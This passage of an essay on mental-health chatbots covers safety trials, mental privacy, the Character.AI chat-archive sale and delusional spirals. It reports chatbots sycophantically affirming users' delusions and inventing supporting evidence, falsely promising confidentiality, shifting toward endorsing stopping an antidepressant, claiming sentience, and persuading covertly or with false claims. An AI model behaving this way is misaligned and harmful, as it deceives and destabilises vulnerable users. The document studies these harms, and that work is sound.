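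The Therabot figures show how much work supervision could involve. Its users sent roughly 27,600 messages, so staff corrected only about one reply in 2,100, but the 28 interventions of both kinds amount to about one for every four users. At that rate per user, a service with a million users would need around 264,000 interventions in eight weeks.

Trials of this size also cannot detect rare harms. If no serious incident occurs in a group of people, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three divided by the size of the group. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but with 60 people using ChatGPT, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 20. Researchers would need to follow about 60,000 people to be 95% sure of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 20,000 users. They would also have to look for it, and 23 of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues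 reviewed reported no systematic safety monitoring.

Therabot's developers do not claim that their trial justifies unsupervised use. Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning about users in crisis. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) still call the usefulness and safety of general-purpose models in mental health care uncertain.

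Defenders reply that restrictions carry uncertainty too, since no trial has shown that taking chatbots away from distressed people is safe. The small trial by Kuta and colleagues also found no sign that ordinary ChatGPT helps much less than a purpose-built app. Companies have since changed how their models respond to people in crisis, so older failures may overstate the present danger. These are reasonable grounds for not banning the products while research continues, but they do not show that the products are safe. Companies that profit from the uncertainty also have little reason to pay for large safety studies unless someone requires them.

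### A small benefit to many and a severe harm to few

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year. One in ten gains the equivalent of about a week (0.02 years) of good health. Fifty people suffer a severe harm, such as death or lasting disability, and each loses 30 healthy years. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Together, the users gain 2,000 healthy years and lose 1,500. The table compares this with three other possibilities.

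| Option | Healthy years gained | Healthy years lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chatbot as it is | 2,000 | 1,500 | +500 |
| Add safeguards that halve the severe harms but lose a tenth of the benefit | 1,800 | 750 | +1,050 |
| Withdraw it, and everyone stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw it, and half the users move to a system that is equally helpful but twice as dangerous | 1,000 | 1,500 | −500 |

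On these numbers, open access with safeguards has the best outcome, and withdrawal does harm if enough people switch to something worse. But this result depends on adding together weeks gained by some people and lives lost by others. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help might give the losses extra weight. If a lost year gets more than four-thirds the weight of a gained year, leaving the chatbot as it is becomes worse than withdrawing it.

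The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a football match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers, but Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, no number of slightly better weeks could justify fifty ruined lives.

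A defender can answer that nobody knows in advance who the fifty will be. Each user can expect, on average, to gain about 0.7 days of good health and lose about 0.5, and a reasonable person might accept that gamble. But this answer works only if everyone faces the same risk. If all fifty belong to a group of 10,000 people with a history of psychosis, each member of that group can expect to lose about 55 days and gain less than one. That is a terrible gamble for them, however much everyone else benefits. Safeguards would have to protect this group in particular, even if the total benefit to all users would exceed the total harm without safeguards.

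### What would count against open access

Large studies of ordinary use could weaken the case for open access most. Researchers could take a very large group of adults, encourage some at random to use a general-purpose chatbot for personal problems, and track everyone's hospital admissions and deaths for several years. A higher rate of severe crises in the encouraged group would count heavily against open access, especially if the crises occurred despite current safeguards. If the risk fell mainly on people with particular illnesses, the results would support restricting access for those people rather than for everyone.

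People might also improve as much from keeping a diary or working through a free self-help booklet as from using a chatbot, which would leave defenders of open access with less benefit to weigh against the harms. Trials would need to last long enough to show whether early gains persist and whether users become less likely to seek help from other people.

Researchers could test the argument about substitution by following people after a service closes or starts refusing them. When Woebot closed in 2025, its users had to find something else or go without. If most people in that position turned to friends or doctors, or simply stopped without getting worse, closing a risky service would do much less harm than its defenders fear.

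## The case that observing minds is itself the main danger

Clinical control and open access with safeguards both require a person or program to examine what people confide, as the Therabot trial's staff and OpenAI's classifiers did. A third group sees this examination as the greater danger. They put mental privacy first, meaning a person's control over who can access their thoughts and feelings and what others can infer about them.

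### Why a thought might need privacy

The best-known defenders of mental privacy began with concerns about brain scanners and headsets. In 2017 the bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed mental privacy as a new human right, because devices that record brain activity might reveal things a person had chosen not to say. In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), Nita Farahany, who teaches law and philosophy at Duke University, treats mental privacy as part of a broader right to cognitive liberty, or self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences.

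Both came to think that protecting brain data was not enough. In 2022 Ienca and Gianclaudio Malgieri argued for protecting "mental data", which they define as any data that someone can process to infer a person's mental states, including thoughts, emotions and motives. In 2024 Patrick Magee, Ienca and Farahany argued that laws limited to neural data miss other measurements that reveal states of mind, such as heart rate and eye movements. By the 2022 definition, a conversation with ChatGPT about a failing marriage is mental data, even without a brain sensor.

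Observation may do harm even if nobody misuses the record. A new father might type that he regrets having the baby, read the sentence back, and realise that he is exhausted. Had he not written the thought down, it would have gone by the evening. But if he suspects that a stranger may one day read it, he may never write it, and so lose the chance to work out what he meant.

Some evidence suggests that people avoid sensitive subjects when they feel watched. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Chatbot users seem much less inhibited, since millions of them confide in products that store what they write. Users may not mind this or may not know about it. Researchers could find out by clearly telling a random half of users who can read their messages.

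People also choose to type, which makes a chat log different from a brain scan taken against someone's will. But the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in her theory of privacy, thinks the expectations of the setting in which a person shared information still apply to it afterward, so a patient who tells a doctor about her drinking has not agreed that the doctor may tell her employer. The father agreed, at most, to let a company process his message to answer it.

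### How a confidence becomes usable against someone

Suppose a teacher writes to a companion chatbot late at night. She says that she sleeps badly, dreads her classes and keeps missing the first lesson on Mondays, but she does not mention alcohol.

She writes freely because the listener seems attentive and private. Small design details can encourage this. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, compared two chatbots in an experiment with 50 people. One varied its pauses to suit what the user had just written, as a counsellor might, and the other kept a fixed rhythm. People disclosed more deeply to the first. The experiment tested only signs of listening, but chatbots can also give signs of privacy. In the consumer groups' test of Character.AI, for example, they falsely promised confidentiality.

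A model may then infer from the teacher's poor sleep and missed Mondays that she drinks too much. The guess could be wrong, but she will probably never see it and so cannot correct it. The service also keeps a log of her exact words and the date long after she has recovered, whereas a friend would forget most of the conversation within a month.

Later, someone she never had in mind gets access. The company may be sold, start selling advertising, have its data stolen or receive a court order. The teacher's former husband might want the log for a custody dispute, and an insurer might want the guess about alcohol.

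More observability makes misuse easier, but it doesn't show that misuse has happened. A company has the capability if it could work out from a user's messages that she drinks, and access if it holds those messages. It has a motive if it would gain from using the guess against her, for example by sending her offers at the hour when she is weakest. Misuse occurs only when the company or somebody else uses the guess against her. Evidence for one of these four things is not evidence for the others, and most laboratory studies examine only capability.

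### What models can work out

In 2024, Heinrich Peters, Moran Cerf and Sandra Matz tested how well GPT-4 could judge personality from a conversation. They compared the model's estimates of five traits with people's answers to a questionnaire. A correlation of 0 would mean the estimates carried no information, and 1 would mean a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.44 when the researchers told the chatbot to draw out relevant information, 0.22 when they put more weight on natural conversation, and 0.12 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant.

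In an older study of Facebook users by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, colleagues' judgements of a person's traits correlated at 0.27 with the person's own, and spouses' at 0.58. By this rough comparison, GPT-4 judged people worse than a colleague would when the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant, and considerably better than a colleague when the operator had set it to probe. Participants found the probing version just as pleasant and natural as the version designed to seem natural, so they would have had little reason to become guarded.

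Depression is easier to detect, at least in an interview about mental health. In a 2023 study, Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave 145 depression assessments to Med-PaLM 2, a Google model trained on medical text. Its accuracy was between 80% and 84%, statistically indistinguishable from that of human clinical raters. These figures need to be compared with a baseline, because if 30% of the people interviewed were depressed, a program that labeled everybody healthy would be right 70% of the time.

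Everyday writing gives weaker signals. Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) analysed the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients, using only what patients with depression had written before the diagnosis appeared in their medical records. Given two patients, only one of whom would be diagnosed, their model picked the right one 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is about as accurate as common screening questionnaires, and the model predates today's language models.

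An inaccurate mental health classifier can still do harm, because when a condition is rare, most of the people flagged may not have it. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of people with a psychotic disorder and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 have such a disorder, it would flag 800 correctly and 9,900 wrongly. An insurer that bought this list and raised premiums for everyone on it would mostly penalise people without the disorder, who would not know why they were paying more.

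Removing names does not make the record safe either. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked the models to guess facts such as where the users lived and what they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, points out that many people do not realise how easily months of detailed chats can identify them.

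These studies probably understate what a chatbot company can learn from reflective use, because users often state the sensitive fact outright. A man who asks whether his lithium explains his tremor, for example, has told the company that he takes a psychiatric drug.

### Does knowing someone make them easier to manipulate?

The fear is that a system with a record of someone's insecurities could use them to steer that person. Early experiments gave this fear some support. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's personality or values were more influential than untailored ones, although the studies relied heavily on people's own ratings of the messages. Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged short online debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent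 moved towards its side were 81% higher than in debates between two humans. Without those facts, its advantage over human debaters was not statistically significant.

Larger political experiments found much smaller effects from personalisation. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers, with more than 8,000 participants, and found them no more persuasive on average than its generic messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) then reported three experiments with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions, while changes in training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and changes in instructions by up to 27%. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and they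 also made more false ones. Persuasion seems to depend more on making a convincing general argument, true or false, than on knowing the reader.

Both studies tested open arguments. A companion that nudges someone over months might work differently, and a recent field experiment comes closer to testing that. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The margin of error included zero, and there was no clear sign that the effect grew with time. One openly persuasive conversation moved people about ten times as far. The estimate covers everyone who received the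 covert chatbot, including any who seldom raised the subject, so it measures the practical effect of such a campaign more than the effect of each hidden argument.

These results are good evidence that a chatbot with a psychological profile cannot substantially change a healthy adult's politics without their noticing. They are weaker evidence about the people whom defenders of mental privacy worry about most. The participants were not, as a group, in crisis, and they had heard arguments about taxes and welfare before and could discuss them with others. A woman deciding at three in the morning whether her sister is plotting against her may have no one else to ask. The chatbots in these experiments also had far less personal detail than someone might confide over a year. The experiments usually measured survey answers, and none tested whether lonely people bought subscriptions they could not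 afford or stopped seeing friends.

The timing of an offer could matter more than tailoring its wording to the user's personality. An operator that knows a user has just lost her job can make the offer that night, even if the wording is generic. Researchers can hardly test this directly, because an ethics board would not let them exploit people in distress.

### When records have reached other people

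Intimate records can be misused without persuasion or a personality model. In 2020 a blackmailer who had obtained the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded about €200 from individual patients and threatened to publish their therapy notes.

BetterHelp, an American company that connects clients with human therapists online, is a commercial example. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of promising to keep health information private and then sharing clients' data, including email addresses and answers to an intake questionnaire, with Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising. According to the FTC, BetterHelp used the fact that people had been in therapy to have Facebook find similar people and show them BetterHelp's advertisements. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million and admitted no wrongdoing.

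The FTC accused BetterHelp of passing on information about who had sought therapy, not what clients told their therapists. Knowing who had sought help was valuable enough by itself. Much of the commercial value of mental data may come from helping advertisers choose whom to approach, so the small effects in the persuasion experiments do not establish how useful the data would be to them.

Courts can also make a company hand over records it wants to keep private. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's replies for copies of their articles. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI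 to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

This access involved no misuse. The publishers wanted evidence of copying, and the court limited who could see the logs and for what purpose. But the users were not involved in the dispute, and those who had deleted their chats could reasonably have believed they were gone. Psychotherapists' notes have stronger protection in the same courts. In 1996 the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that lets patients keep confidential conversations with a licensed psychotherapist out of federal cases, partly because people would otherwise hesitate to speak openly.

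### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, as its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Because it had stored users' conversations on its servers, they were among the assets it could sell to pay its creditors.

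The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes the archive as holding the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered by minors. Some users discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. The company linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and gave risk scores to users it flagged.

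Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The same policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if somebody bought the business. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". The office also noted that the company had revised the policy on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

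The date of that revision matters under American bankruptcy law. Since 2005, a bankrupt company whose policy forbids giving customers' personal information to outsiders has needed a court's approval to sell that information against the policy, and the court must first have an independent ombudsman appointed. But this rule depends on the policy in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy, so a company could weaken its promise a few months earlier. The Trustee's office asked for the earlier versions of Character.AI's policy and an account of how the company had told users about the changes.

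The court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging. Oregon's Department of Justice announced this on 18 November in Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). An ombudsman can examine a sale and advise the judge but cannot veto it.

By then the company had a prospective buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was set up in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. It required a court order allowing the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protecting the buyer from claims over earlier conversations. Character.AI's assurances about user consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and the contract did not commit the buyer to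 any privacy or safety rules after that.

A bipartisan group of 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer could ignore deletion requests, use the data for any purpose and resell it. They asked the judge to reject the bidder and to allow a sale only if it excluded children's chats and other sensitive data and set conditions to protect users. The judge nevertheless accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, without approving the sale itself, after the company named its backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the Trustee's office and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder.

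Smirks and Pangs won the auction at the start of December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.AI's technology for $20 million, which The News International reports does not include chat histories. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company rejected the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. It said the information would go to the buyer so that people could keep their accounts, characters and conversations, and that the buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or any data associated with them.

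As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed approval from the bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, who had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to close the deal around the end of the month.

Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but it depends on the company knowing who is a minor. The transfer may still include the data of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. In its statement, the company also didn't say what it would do with the children's data it kept back. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, adds that Character.AI trained models on users' conversations, and that a model may retain personal information after the company deletes the conversation. In earlier cases over children's data and face recognition, the FTC ordered companies to destroy the models they had built as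 well as the data. Jones thinks Judge Shannon should pause the sale until he knows what went into these models.

Adults have less protection. They can delete their accounts before the sale closes, if they hear about it. Saubestre argued that customers should at least have to opt in before their data moves to a buyer. The company's best answer is that many users want to keep their characters and histories, and those who ignored an email would lose them. The buyer could meet that concern by holding the old chats untouched until each user logs in and chooses, though it would probably pay less for an archive on those terms.

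So far the case is about access to the chats changing hands. The risk scores show that the capability already exists. There are also possible motives. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* points out that long, candid conversations are useful for training chatbots to sound human and keep people engaged. Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. But there is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans to do anything except run the service. The attorneys general object mainly that the contract would not stop it if it changed its plans or resold the company.

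### The same records can reveal harm

Strict limits on observation have a serious drawback, because stored conversations are often the best evidence that a chatbot has hurt someone. Families who sued chatbot companies relied on saved messages to show what the chatbot had written to a relative before a death. Anthropic could measure how often Claude flattered people about their relationships only because it could analyse hundreds of thousands of conversations.

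Privacy advocates can accept much of this and still ask who needs to keep the record, and for how long. Users could store transcripts on their own devices and give them to a lawyer or doctor when they choose. Researchers could study conversations that volunteers donate. A program could check each message for signs of danger as it arrives and keep nothing. But a user who is delusional may delete the transcript, volunteers may differ from other users, and a program that checks one message at a time will miss a decline over six weeks. Whether such checks protect people at all is a separate question.

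Character.AI's risk scores illustrate the problem with relying on good intentions. The scores may help a safety team find users at risk, but they also give a later owner a list of vulnerable people. The operator that created the list cannot guarantee how a later owner will use it unless the law binds that owner too.

The privacy case is a strong argument for short storage times and binding rules on data transfers. It is a weaker argument against any automated reading of messages, since a chatbot has to process a message to answer it. It is also weaker for users who want the chatbot to remember them, because banning all memory would make the service worse for them without their agreement.

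### What would weaken the case for strict limits

Better evidence about manipulation could reduce the fear of it, and researchers can collect some without harming anyone. Volunteers could share months of their chatbot conversations with a research team. One chatbot with access to this history could try to persuade them to do something beneficial, such as booking an overdue medical appointment, while another tried without it. If the history made no difference, even among lonely or distressed volunteers, an operator would probably gain little from using it to exploit people, but a large difference would be the clearest warning so far that such exploitation could work.

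A long record of companies keeping their privacy promises would also weaken the case. Independent auditors could track stored conversations at several companies for ten years, including companies that fail or change owners, and publish every breach, court order and new use. If the conversations nearly always stayed where users expected, access would look much less likely to lead to misuse than Vastaamo and BetterHelp suggest.

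Studies might also show that storing conversations saves lives. A company could randomly assign consenting users to have their conversations either kept for a year or deleted within days, then compare the number of psychiatric emergencies in each group. If long storage clearly led to fewer emergencies, defenders of mental privacy would have to say how much harm they would accept to avoid keeping records.

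None of these results would persuade someone who thinks a company wrongs people simply by keeping their half-formed thoughts. That person might reconsider if users read a plain account of what the company stores, infers and may later sell, and then kept confiding as before.

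## How a supportive conversation can destabilise a vulnerable person

In the consumer groups' test of Character.AI, the chatbot's early replies urged caution about stopping an antidepressant, but later ones supported stopping. The researcher was only playing a patient, but a real patient's beliefs might have shifted along with the replies, with each shift prompting the next. Some psychiatrists suspect that delusions, which are beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them, grow during chatbot use partly through this kind of loop.

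### The feedback loop

Suppose an employee learns that his team went to lunch without him.

1. He writes to a chatbot that his colleagues may be excluding him.
2. The reply restates his suspicion more fluently and confidently than he did, perhaps describing "a painful pattern of exclusion". One lunch has become a pattern.
3. He takes the reply as confirmation. He now seems to have a second opinion from a well-informed outsider.
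4. His next message starts from the stronger belief. He asks why they planned it, and mentions a meeting that went quiet when he came in. With the earlier endorsement now part of the conversation, the next reply is likely to go further.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this process bidirectional belief amplification. The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot may have no beliefs, and the paper uses "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand. But a person reading its replies may still feel that somebody agrees with them.

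In their account, the loop depends on tendencies in both the chatbot and the user. The chatbot is sycophantic and readily adopts whatever role the conversation suggests. The user, like most people, gives more weight to information that fits what he already thinks and assumes that a fluent speaker is knowledgeable. Illness can strengthen these habits. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. An isolated user also has no friend to tell him that the lunch was arranged at the last minute.

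Researchers have tested some of these steps much more thoroughly than others. The second has good evidence, as many studies have found that models agree with users too readily. For the third, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. However, the experiment was short, the participants were members of the general public, and overconfidence about a quarrel is very different from delusion.

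Dohnány and colleagues tested whether the steps could form a loop by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play the excluded employee and another play the chatbot. They ran 300 conversations, varying the employee's initial paranoia and giving the chatbot one of six conversational styles, from feeding suspicion to asking open questions. Paranoia in either side's message predicted more paranoia in the other side's next message. But the researchers had told some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia, and no human took part. They describe much of their proposal as speculative. A full test would require deliberately feeding the suspicions of people at risk of psychosis, which no ethics board would allow.

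### Ten affirmations and no new evidence

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how far repeated agreement could move someone. The employee starts out thinking there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that his colleagues are plotting against him. He then receives ten replies that affirm the suspicion.

How much each reply should change his belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reply would be if the plot were real than if it were not. If he treats every affirmation as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, he multiplies his odds that the plot is real by 1.5 each time.

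| Affirmations received | Odds that the plot is real | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |
| 6 | 1.27 to 1 | 56% |
| 8 | 2.85 to 1 | 74% |
| 10 | 6.41 to 1 | 87% |

He ends up 87% sure there is a plot, although he has learned nothing about his colleagues. If the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not there was a plot, the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and he should still be at 10%. He has also counted the same affirmation ten times. Even if the first one had justified a ratio of 1.5, the nine repetitions would have added nothing, and he should have stopped at about 14%.

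Small differences between people greatly change the outcome. Someone who doubles the odds after each reply would reach 99% after ten replies. If the employee also asks three friends, and each friend's denial cancels one affirmation, he ends at about 65% instead of 87%.

### A perfect reasoner can spiral too

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether someone careful enough to avoid the employee's obvious mistake would be safe. It simulates a user who always updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

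In their example, a woman wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she starts out 50% sure. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so if she is 70% sure vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When it replies impartially, it reports one at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. She assumes every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, the same ratio as in the employee's case.

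Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of a falsehood about vaccines. This almost never happened when every reply was impartial. It happened half the time when every reply was sycophantic, because the replies carried no information about vaccines and only entrenched the opinion the user had stated first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, it happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

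They then tried two remedies. In the first, the chatbot could report only true evidence, though it could still choose which. In the second, the user knew that chatbots can be sycophantic and tried to work out how sycophantic this one was. Both remedies made spirals rarer, but neither eliminated them. A chatbot can support a false belief by selecting true facts, which is harder to notice than making facts up. The informed user was in most danger from a moderately sycophantic chatbot, because the user could recognise one that agreed nearly all the time.

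The employee starts out 10% confident in his suspicion and needs 17 more affirmations than denials to become 99% sure, while the woman starts out more confident and needs 12. If she were only 10% confident, she would voice her suspicion one time in ten, so a sycophantic chatbot would usually talk her out of it. The employee raises his suspicion every time, because people tend to write about what frightens them even when they think it improbable. The model may therefore understate the danger to an anxious person who keeps returning to an unlikely fear.

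In another respect, the simulation probably overstates the danger, because the simulated woman gets information only from the chatbot, never from a leaflet or a nurse. The simulation shows that good reasoning would not be enough to protect someone in her position, but it does not show how many people are in that position.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Real conversations contain several steps of the loop. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half included discussion of whether the AI was sentient. One of the 19 died by suicide.

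The research team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. They then used a Gemini model to mark which codes applied to each message, given the three messages before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Corrected for chance, this agreement was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.61 among the human raters themselves.

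In 36.3% of the chatbots' messages, the model found a reflective summary, which rephrases what the user just wrote to show understanding. In 37.5%, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had great significance. Moore and colleagues often saw the two together, in replies that rephrased an idea, extended it and then praised its implications as enormous. This pattern closely matches the second step of the loop. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages.

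After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as they did after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been both more affectionate and more talkative.

Reflective summaries are not harmful in themselves. Counsellors use them constantly, and ELIZA's DOCTOR script did little else. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of ordinary users, so their study cannot show whether 36.3% is unusually high. A summary is more worrying when it makes a doubtful claim sound firmer, but the code does not separate those cases from harmless ones.

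How the team recruited participants also limits the results. They advertised a survey about chatbots causing unintentional harm, relied on word of mouth and referrals from journalists, and received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI. They excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 participants appear deluded and the study cannot show how common spirals are. People who still believed their delusions would have had little reason to volunteer. The team had no medical records, and only four participants gave their age or sex. They attributed 81% of the chats to GPT-4o, an older model, though they could not tell which model nine of the participants had used.

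### How often it happens on Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million ordinary consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, instead of selected cases. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or the University of Toronto. They looked for disempowerment, by which they mean that a person comes to hold false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

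A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as severe, meaning that the replies confirmed delusional beliefs or presented fabricated information. For conversations rated moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the user had adopted the false belief, such as acting on it. It found such signs in 0.048% of all conversations, or about one in 2,100.

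These proportions are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would be severe. They also give evidence about the loop's later steps. Among about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, sycophantic agreement was the most common cause and outright invention was rare. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. In one group of conversations, the AI treated technical glitches and chance encounters at work as proof of organised surveillance.

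The true rate could be higher or lower than these figures. Sharma and colleagues think they have undercounted harm, because a user who acts on a false belief may never tell Claude about doing so. But the classifier cannot check facts, and a woman whose former husband really is tracking her phone may write much the same messages as someone with a delusion. The researchers report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

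The rates are also per conversation. One person in a long spiral might account for dozens of conversations, so the share of users affected could be quite different.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains on such ratings could therefore unintentionally strengthen the second step of the loop.

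### Tests with simulated users

Researchers compare chatbots under the same conditions by writing the user's side of the conversation or having a language model play it. Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) used 12-step conversations in which a delusion gradually develops. In their paper, *The Psychogenic Machine*, they report that every model tested tended to some degree to reinforce the delusions, and they attribute much of this to sycophancy. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) started from reported cases of severe harm, including psychosis and suicide, and simulated many variations to find where models failed to respond to growing distress. Their scenarios resemble real events more closely but reflect the cases that journalists and lawyers chose to publicise.

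*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that once developers train a model on a fixed set of test prompts, its score on them reveals less about how it will behave elsewhere. A scripted user also cannot react to the model's replies, so these tests miss how the replies affect what the user says next.

A more recent audit avoids both problems by having a model improvise the user's messages. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) combined five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief, permission for something risky or a closer bond with the chatbot. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The researchers ran each of the 30 resulting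 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user in conversations with nine chatbots: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Its instructions were to stay in character and try to cause a safety failure within ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole for "concerning behavior" from 1 to 10 and on a dozen other clinical measures, while Sonnet 4.5 scored the individual exchanges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. The audit included no models released in 2026, so its ranking is weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

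The AI's replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. They also worsened as conversations went on, fastest for those two conditions. Replies to a simulated psychologically healthy adult who wanted the same six things scored significantly lower for concern, which suggests that the user's vulnerability led to the worse replies. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, reports that replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. This is the most direct evidence that one bad reply helps produce the next, although the user was simulated.

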